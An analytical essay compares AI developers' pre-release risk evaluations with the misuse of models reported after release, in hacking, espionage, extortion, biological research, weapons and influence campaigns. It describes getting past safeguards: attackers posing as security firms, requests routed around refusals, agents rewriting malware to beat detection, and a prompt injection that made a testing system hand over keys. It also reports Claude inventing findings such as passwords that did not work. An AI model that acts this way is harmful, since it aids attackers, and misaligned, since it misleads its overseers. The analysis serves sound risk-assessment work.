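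Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send fraudulent messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in phishing in 2023, although ChatGPT had come out in November 2022 and studies had found that language models write effective phishing emails. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit, saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away web addresses. If losing free addresses reduced phishing so much, writing the emails probably wasn't what had been holding the criminals back.

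Researchers may also have tested the wrong skill. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately make their emails look suspicious so that only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a benchmark for writing convincing emails would give high scores to models that these scammers have no use for.

The phishing figures are only suggestive, because they count attacks and don't measure whether attacks became more effective. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also accept that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology. They assessed one use in detail, an attacker asking a chatbot technical questions, and rated the risk as moderate because it gave the attacker limited advantages. That rating soon mattered less, since attackers moved on to agents that carry out the work themselves. But the change supports their broader point that evaluators need to study how attackers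 use models as well as what models can do.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

The largest published study of such behaviour is Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). It covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, after automated safeguards and staff investigations had identified them. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. They included only accounts with enough detail for this, so the 832 are neither all of the banned accounts nor a random sample of them.

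About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's tool that lets a model write and run software. Most used it to prepare attacks. The model helped 69% develop malware or other tools, while only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a victim's network.

Each account also received a risk score from 0 to 100, based on how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues say that better detection may have contributed to the rise. To see how, suppose that 1,000 people misuse the model in each half-year, and 400 of them are medium or high risk.

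| | Medium or high risk, caught | Low risk, caught | Share of caught accounts at medium or high risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 120 of 400 (30%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 33% |
| Second half | 300 of 400 (75%) | 240 of 600 (40%) | 56% |

The company would see the same rise with no change in its users if it had become two and a half times as good at catching the more dangerous ones. That is a large improvement for six months, so at least some of the increase is probably real. Guru and colleagues also found more accounts using the model for steps that normally come after a break-in, such as listing the user accounts on a victim's system.

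Even a real rise in the scores would not show that successful attacks had increased. Guru and colleagues add the three parts of the score rather than multiplying them, so someone who builds working malware scores high even when there is no known victim. This is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate but much weaker as a measure of harm. They state that the scores "are not predictions of whether an attack will be successful".

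Benchmark scores rose over roughly the same period as this trend, but almost any two quantities that rise over the same year will correlate. Anthropic's models, its monitoring and attackers' familiarity with AI may all have changed in that time, and a comparison of two half-years can't separate these causes.

### Espionage and extortion

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code to steal data from organisations and threaten to publish it. The scheme may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including hospitals and government bodies. Most ransom demands were between $75,000 and $500,000.

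In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a larger campaign, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Its *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. It got Claude to cooperate by claiming to work for legitimate security firms. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so people had to check the results. A capture-the-flag score would not reveal this problem, because the grader automatically rejects wrong answers and the model can try again without penalty.

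Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. One case involved an espionage group whose methods and targets were consistent with Russian state interests. The group planned or carried out operations against more than 20 organisations, mainly Ukrainian and other European government bodies, diplomats and drone manufacturers. AI helped at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When security software detected one of the group's tools, AI agents rewrote the tool until the software no longer detected it.

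The extortion case in the same report involves suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group already known for stealing data and demanding payment. They searched for exposed passwords and access keys, and one operator scanned 1.8 million Android apps. In one break-in, they went from a single stolen key to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. In another, they used a software provider to reach the data of roughly 200 of its customers.

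Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable and new, and says they are not typical. It can see only what people do with Claude, and it publishes no estimate of how much misuse it misses. Some attackers are especially hard to count because they use stolen access keys, so their activity appears under a legitimate customer's name. One activist ran a month-long campaign this way.

### Speed, scale and depth

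In the September 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm people caused with AI than they would have without it, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. The definition resembles the one used in uplift trials, but the report's cases have no control group. The activist, for example, broke into at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations, but Anthropic's investigators can only guess how many the activist would have broken into without AI.

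Much of what they describe is also uplift that a trial would not detect. Suppose an attacker succeeds against 10% of targets with or without AI, but AI lets them attack 100 organisations a month instead of ten. A trial that measured success per target would find no uplift, even though the number of victims rose from one to ten a month. Rule-out arguments are usually based on the assumption that a model adds no harm if it doesn't improve anyone's chance of success. That assumption is unsafe in cybersecurity, because saving labour lets the same people make many more attempts.

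Anthropic reports that the main change was that AI did work that had previously required a team. The attacks mostly relied on familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws that victims hadn't fixed. The company claims that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier, which is plausible, but it gives no measured comparison with similar groups working without AI.

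### The system cards beside the cases

To check a card against later misuse, we need to know which model the attackers used. Anthropic's accounts of the two 2025 cases name Claude Code but not the model version. The 2026 report names only the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families, each of which includes several models. The closest available comparison is therefore with the cards for models that were fairly new at the time of each case.

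| | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber-risk judgment in the card | No catastrophically risky capabilities | Meaningfully better at tasks useful to attackers and defenders, so Anthropic added safeguards |
| Misuse reported later | Extortion of at least 17 organisations, and espionage against about 30 | Espionage and extortion campaigns involving Sonnet, Haiku and Opus models |
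| Prediction about test scores | Improvement would continue in later models | Scores on other cyber benchmarks would rise quickly |
| Prediction about misuse | No number, type of victim or deadline | No number, type of victim or deadline |

The later cases are consistent with the judgment that Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were not catastrophically risky. In the card, Anthropic estimated the direct cost of cyberattacks at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. If each of the 17 extortion victims had lost $50 million, the total would have been $850 million, or less than 1% of the lower figure. But almost any amount of ordinary crime would be consistent with that judgment, so this agreement is a weak test of the evaluations.

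The card was more accurate about the form misuse might take. Anthropic was concerned that models could help unskilled groups attack poorly protected targets, or let expert groups run more operations at once, and it identified automation as the main barrier. The cases fit this description well, but Anthropic offered it as something to watch for and did not say how likely such misuse was with these models.

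The card comes closer to a testable claim about the puzzles that involved exploiting software on a remote server. Anthropic described these as effective for ruling out dangerous capabilities, because a model without those skills was unlikely to run operations by itself or meaningfully assist experts. It considered consistent success on them to be probably a minimum requirement for meaningful help. With 30 attempts at each puzzle, Opus 4 solved five of the nine and Sonnet 4 solved three. Within months, attackers were using Claude for most of the hands-on work in an espionage campaign.

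If the spies used either of these models, solving the puzzles was probably too strict a requirement for giving serious help. The campaign relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security tools, so the model could contribute a great deal without being consistently good at writing exploits. The evidence does not refute the requirement, because the model version is unknown and both models had solved most of the easy puzzles, which might count as having the skill. Still, anyone who had used these scores to rule out serious help had reason to reconsider by November 2025. The Opus 4.6 card nevertheless gives the same rationale for the puzzles.

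Anthropic had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities in either card. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the Opus 4.6 card, objects that this leaves the company's response to its own discretion. The evaluations are also harder to check without a defined limit that a model could have exceeded. The Opus 4.6 card does cite the two 2025 cases as a reason to watch cyber capabilities more closely, so here observed misuse influenced the risk assessment instead of being predicted by it.

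### Whole operations or new exploits

In its September 2026 report, Anthropic argues that attackers using AI throughout an operation pose a greater risk than the bulk production of exploits that many commentators worry about. If so, this matters for evaluations because many test how well a model finds and exploits a single flaw.

Developers had also considered whole operations. Anthropic treated its network challenges as key indicators of catastrophic risk. It also tested Opus 4 on three simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines, using software designed to help a model coordinate an attack. In the card, Anthropic reports only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude Sonnet 3.7, which gives outsiders little to compare with later events. The list of tests in the Opus 4.6 card no longer includes these networks. Anthropic's *Detailed cyber evaluations of Claude 4* (2025) adds that Opus 4 had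 become markedly better at changing its approach when an attempt failed. That is a useful warning sign, because persistence and flexibility matter more in a long operation than in a single puzzle.

AISI's ranges also test long sequences of steps. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model's gains were more striking on these simulations than on puzzles. But a range covers only the middle of a criminal operation. It leaves out choosing victims, tricking employees, sorting through stolen records and negotiating a ransom, all of which attackers used AI for in at least one of Anthropic's cases. The espionage group automatically rewrote its tools in response to active defences, which AISI's earlier ranges did not have. AISI has said it is adding them.

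Anthropic's claim is plausible, but its evidence is biased because the company chose striking cases. An operation against 40 victims is more striking than one person studying a piece of software for flaws. It may also be easier to recognise as criminal, since legitimate security researchers look for flaws too. In the study of 832 accounts, preparation was far more common than work inside a victim's network.

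The September report includes a group that used Claude to search for flaws around the clock. One of the group's automated workflows found more than a dozen possible previously unknown flaws in network equipment in one month. Stopping tests for exploits would therefore be a mistake. Tests that measure only autonomy would be incomplete, because Anthropic found that people had directed every step of several of the most serious break-ins.

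The puzzles and ranges measure whether a model can attack a system on a user's behalf, so they don't cover attacks that use a victim's own AI tools against it. In one case Anthropic describes, criminals planted malicious instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then handed over the access keys it held. Tests such as AgentDojo, which measure how agents respond to hidden instructions, are more relevant to this kind of attack.

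### Why the strongest models have no reported cases

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Mythos Preview scored perfectly on Cybench and did very well on AISI's ranges. If high scores predict misuse, the absence of cases might look like a failed prediction.

It can't be read that way, because Anthropic responded to the capability by restricting its use. *Section 3*, a set of notes on the Mythos Preview system card, explains that the company released the model only to trusted cyber defenders. If one in 50,000 ordinary users would try to misuse such a model, and 1,000 people had access, there would be a 98% chance of no attempts even if the defenders were no more trustworthy than anyone else. According to Anthropic, Mythos also has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so attempts by people with access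 might fail.

There is some evidence that criminals wanted more capable models than they could get. One Russian-speaking group tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, and attacked about 30 AI companies in four days as part of a related campaign. Every attempt to reach the model failed, which suggests that limited access prevented at least some misuse, though how much is hard to judge from a single group.

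Developers can also respond by changing the model itself. *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi's commentary on that model's system card, describes Opus 5 as weaker at cyber offence than the Mythos models, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training. If Opus 5 later has few misuse cases, explaining that by its general ability would be misleading.

A better test may come when models that anyone can download reach the same level. Attackers would then have the capability without the restrictions, though no provider would be monitoring how they used it. In 2025, AISI found that downloadable models were six to ten months behind the leading ones on its cyber tests. The gap has since narrowed, but AISI cautions that downloadable models may not repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview.

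### Evidence from outside Anthropic

Other organisations confirm parts of this account. Microsoft published a report in July 2026 on a method of theft and malware delivery that the Russian-linked group used, and Anthropic's attribution of the group matches earlier public reporting. This makes it more likely that the attacks happened as described, but it doesn't establish how much AI contributed, which Anthropic is best placed to see. Verizon included some of the results from the 832 accounts in its annual report on data breaches, but this is the same data, so it isn't a second source.

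According to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, Google's threat intelligence group and OpenAI had both reported by early 2025 that attackers were using AI, mostly for modest tasks such as researching victims, fixing faulty code and writing simple scripts. Compared with these reports, Anthropic's later cases suggest a real shift towards agents, although each company monitors only its own services and chooses what to publish.

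## Biological, weapons and influence misuse after release

Anthropic's September 2026 report on its recent cyber cases also covers biology, conventional weapons and political influence. By then, developers had tested their models heavily for biological risks, but Anthropic built its tests for conventional weapons only after it had found people misusing Claude for that purpose. Unlike biological and weapons misuse, influence operations leave public traces, so outsiders can partly measure how many people they reached.

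### What the 2025 biology evaluations concluded

Anthropic reported that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. The company therefore aimed the models' safeguards mostly at novices who might try to recreate known weapons.

Anthropic released Opus 4 with stronger protections, which it called a precautionary response to improving evaluation results. The scores had become too high to rule out help for a novice, but Anthropic still thought them low enough to rule out serious help for an expert.

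Anthropic says it can no longer give that second assurance about its current models. It has restricted a wide range of biological research questions on its newest models, most notably Claude Fable 5.

### Five research projects

The report describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. In May 2026, a safety classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research, planned at a military research institute, would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe joint pain, in ways that might make it more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to AI models from regions where Anthropic offers no service. The platform's developer had set it up so that requests Claude would refuse went to another company's model instead.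 Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, notes that Anthropic didn't say which model that was or whether it answered. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days, and Claude later helped edit write-ups of the same research.

In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers block such requests on Anthropic's stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and then Claude Haiku 4.5, which are in the company's weakest class. Anthropic estimates that the models gave limited, mostly clerical help with analysing data and designing studies.

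In the third case, a customer of an account reseller used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to draft an entire grant application about how poxviruses evade the immune system. Drafting took about an hour, and the classifiers did not block it because the application focused on weakening the virus.

The last two cases concerned toxins. One researcher built a catalogue of venom components and a system for optimising them, with the stated aim of finding new painkillers and other medicines. Such work can be legitimate, and Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug developed from snake venom. The other researcher redesigned toxins for a national research programme and asked Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic's classifier let most of this work through by design, because its purpose was to keep novices from making known weapons.

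### Koblentz's and Weber's readings

Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm. It reports no weapon, outbreak or injury resulting from their work, so the cases are evidence of attempted use rather than of harm. Anthropic concludes that the cases do not show imminent biological threats that Claude has made worse, a conclusion also quoted in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). The company sees them as evidence that researchers linked to certain states are doing significant dual-use work (work with both peaceful and harmful applications) and routinely evade its access controls.

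Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that nobody can tell from these cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. The pathogens are current public health threats, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Armed forces, including those of the United States, also fund research on diseases that could affect their troops. To judge a project, Koblentz would want to know about the researcher's publications, the institution, the funding, and whether the country has an active weapons programme.

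Koblentz accepts that evading access controls can be a sign of secrecy, but says it can also mean that scientists want the best tools for their careers. The second explanation is hard to dismiss, because anyone in a blocked region has to get around the block to use Claude. Suppose 2% of the scientists who do so work for a weapons programme. Learning that one of them used a disguised connection leaves the chance that they work for the programme at 2%, since all the others used one too. A request to keep a toxin's identity vague would be more informative. If weapons researchers made such requests three times as often as other scientists, the chance would rise to about 6% for a scientist who made one.

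Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, reports that Andrew Weber, who oversaw nuclear, chemical and biological defence programmes at the Pentagon under President Obama, reviewed the findings before publication and called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. The published details do not establish this, though Weber may be right about some of the scientists. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company does not know whether anyone meant to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon.

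Weber also wants developers to let only trusted researchers use the most capable biological tools. That proposal doesn't depend on knowing what these scientists intended, because if a provider can't tell a vaccine project from a weapons project by reading the requests, it has a reason to check who is making them.

### What the biological cases say about the evaluations

The people in these cases were trained researchers, whereas much of the testing, including the largest laboratory trial, focused on novices. Several of Anthropic's written trials included biologists with doctorates. But the 2025 safeguards were based on the assumption that novices were the main danger, and none of the five cases fits that assumption.

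Anthropic's published cases don't rule out attempts by novices. Anthropic says its safeguards would probably shut down requests with an openly harmful purpose, and it chose to publish notable and novel cases. It also searched specifically for activity linked to certain state institutions, which are likely to employ professional scientists. Bettelheim and Owens describe a survey of more than 100 national security experts who saw the main threat as AI lowering the barrier for less-skilled actors and for states. Anthropic's cases give some support to the concern about states but provide almost no evidence about unskilled individuals.

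The bird flu case is the closest thing to a check on the claim that older models could not help experts much. An expert used two weak models for weeks, and Anthropic judged the benefit to be small, which was consistent with its evaluations. But Anthropic's investigators knew what the company believed the models could do, so their judgment was not an independent check. Nobody measured how the researcher would have done without the models.

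The same case also shows safeguards moving misuse from stronger models to weaker ones, which would distort any comparison of misuse with test scores.

Opus 5 apparently saved an experienced scientist a lot of writing on the poxvirus grant application. The trials would miss this kind of help because they score workable plans or completed laboratory tasks. Writing a grant application faster does not itself make a virus more dangerous, but a programme that spends less time on paperwork could do more research over several years.

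### Weapons tests that came after the misuse

Anthropic's report includes six cases involving conventional weapons. Volz notes that the context of the Yemeni case points to the Iran-backed Houthi militia. Anthropic developed evaluations for conventional weapons alongside the report, and added classifiers to block weapons work after finding the misuse.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) describes the new tests. Some measure whether a model can find people by linking their social media accounts or working out where they were when they took a photograph or wrote a post. Others measure whether it can write software that guides a simulated drone to a target, drops a payload or navigates without reliable satellite signals. The table compares the six cases with these tests.

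| Case | How far the work got | Closest new test |
|---|---|---|
| Guided rocket and missiles, Yemen | A test launch that appears to have failed | Drone guidance, in part |
| Drone swarm, Russia | Simulation, with some code loaded onto real circuit boards | Drone guidance |
| Defence against torpedoes, China | A specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages | None |
| Electronic warfare software, China | Twelve versions of a planning tool | None |
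| Purchasing for military customers, Russia | Supplier searches and requests for quotes | None |
| Intelligence on microwave weapons, China | Briefings and a 23-page report | None |

A test cannot predict a harm that it does not sample. Developers might have predicted from general coding benchmarks that newer models could write guidance software, because strong models tend to do better at most technical work, but they could not have predicted from those scores which weapons people would try to build or when to add safeguards against them. OpenAI's 2025 framework had no category for conventional weapons, so a model could have passed every threshold in it without anyone considering rockets. This is an example of an assumption Barnett and Thiergart identified, that evaluators have thought of every relevant way to cause harm.

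The new tests separate strong models from weak ones. In the drone guidance test, Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of its simulated launches, and Claude Sonnet 5 on 5%. Across all nine versions of the task, Opus 5 succeeded on 20% of launches and Sonnet 5 on 0.7%. Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, succeeded on 1.6%. In the photograph test, Claude Mythos Preview's median error was 37 kilometres, compared with 151 kilometres for the best human players of a similar online game.

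Anthropic focused on drones partly because its investigators had found people misusing Claude for drone work. The tests were therefore designed around known misuse, and only misuse discovered later could show whether they predict anything. Anthropic also acknowledges that the tests are simulations and do not measure uplift directly. The model works without internet access or a human partner, so Anthropic regards the scores as a lower bound. In the four cases of weapons development, by contrast, people with relevant expertise and access to hardware used Claude to speed up or extend their work.

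The Yemeni group went furthest towards a physical result. It test-fired a guided rocket, and within hours its members returned to Claude to work out what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that they fielded a working weapon. Claude may still have helped a lot despite the apparent failure, since a rocket can fail for reasons unrelated to its software. The group had also built simulation tools that run without Claude, so Anthropic might never learn of a later successful launch.

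### Persuasion in experiments and in the field

Influence operations are covert attempts to sway public opinion. Comparing tests with what happens after release should be easier for these operations than for biological misuse, because researchers can safely measure persuasion in experiments and social media posts often have public view counts.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant discussed a political issue with one of 19 models and rated their agreement with a position on it before and after. People who talked to the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved 11.8 points further towards the position it argued for, on a 100-point scale, than a control group did. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42%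 of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

Models were more persuasive when they made many factual claims, but those claims tended to be less accurate. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that combining the most persuasive settings would produce a shift of 15.9 points.

These are large effects, but the participants were paid, and the conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it is unclear whether people would voluntarily hold long political discussions with an AI. Most of the operations that companies have disrupted published posts and articles rather than trying to draw people into such discussions. In the experiments, a single 200-word message moved opinion by about 7 points, but the participants had agreed to read it.

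The operators struggled mainly to get anyone to read their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a Russian-linked user who generated seven posts with one prompt. OpenAI found six of them on X. The most popular had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. Views therefore varied about 2,600-fold among posts from the same prompt, whereas the four large commercial models in the last of the persuasion experiments differed in persuasive effect by a factor of less than 1.4.

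OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes an operation that promoted a supposed think tank whose elaborate research was largely copied. OpenAI and Anthropic both rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (material confined to one community on one platform) to Six. The table shows a range of results.

| Operation | Reported by | Reported reach | Category |
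|---|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Anthropic | No sign of reaching real people | One |
| About 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles | Anthropic | Little visible engagement | Two |
| Supposed think tank promoted from Russia | OpenAI | Few views for typical posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for each Telegram channel | Low Three |
| Comments and articles about an arrest in Argentina | OpenAI | Single-digit engagement for typical posts, but some articles in regional news outlets | Low Four |
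| Pro-Russian material in the Central African Republic | Anthropic | Daily radio broadcasts, Telegram and local news outlets | Four |

Anthropic found that the widest genuine reach came from state media, which already had an audience. The model often helped mainly by letting a few people do the work of a larger staff. A persuasion test does not measure that saving in labour, just as a trial that measures success per target does not measure an increase in the number of organisations a hacker attacks.

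The low audience figures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Both companies closed the accounts they found, and Anthropic says it disrupted several operations before they could build an audience. Views are also easy to fake. A Turkish company's platform for manipulating Malaysian politics let users choose how many artificial views to give a politician, and someone requested a million for the prime minister. Even an accurate count would show only how many people saw a message, and neither company measured whether the messages changed anyone's mind.

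Conversation may also become more practical than these campaigns suggest. One Iranian opposition network had Claude imitate a real activist and hold live political discussions with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. In a fraud case, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps. The personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks and generated about 2.36 million messages, an average of up to 94 per person. People looking for romance may be far more willing to keep talking than people hearing about tax policy, but the case shows that long conversations with a disguised AI are possible on a large scale outside a survey.

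### How much weight company reports can bear

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies whose models people misused, and they have first-hand knowledge that nobody else could easily get. For example, only the provider could see the group asking why its rocket test had failed, though an outside investigator might eventually have found the debris.

A provider can see only what users do on its own service. In one OpenAI case, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. OpenAI learned that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help only because the same user later asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports. If the user had not brought those reports to ChatGPT, the refusal would have appeared to stop the campaign.

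The companies also choose what to publish. Because Anthropic picked unusual cases, the share involving biology or drones doesn't show how common such misuse is. Gounder notes that no US law required the company to issue the report, so it could stop publishing or change what it includes at any time.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in how readers received the report. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI that could have supported biological weapons*, an Associated Press story, mentions that the company was planning to go public that autumn. A report about dangerous users can make a company's models look powerful and its staff vigilant, although it may also invite regulation. Anthropic's admissions of failure therefore deserve more trust than its claims of success. For example, it admits that a banned operator returned within days, and that Claude complied with one surveillance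 operation across many sessions without any safeguard intervening.

Outsiders can check some of the cases. The investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic the tip about the radio operation in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was involved. Many of the influence campaigns also left public posts and websites. The biological cases are much harder to check because Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists and institutions to protect people who may have done nothing wrong. That decision is reasonable, but without the names, outsiders cannot look up the publications and funding that Koblentz would need to judge the research.

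Individual cases can show that a kind of misuse has happened, but researchers would need regular counts to compare misuse with test scores. Anthropic came closest to providing such a count when it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 biological research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. Gounder points out that Anthropic did not say how many of these efforts had worrying potential uses. If Anthropic published that number, repeated the search after each release and named the models involved, outsiders could start to check whether higher biology scores are followed by more attempts at misuse.
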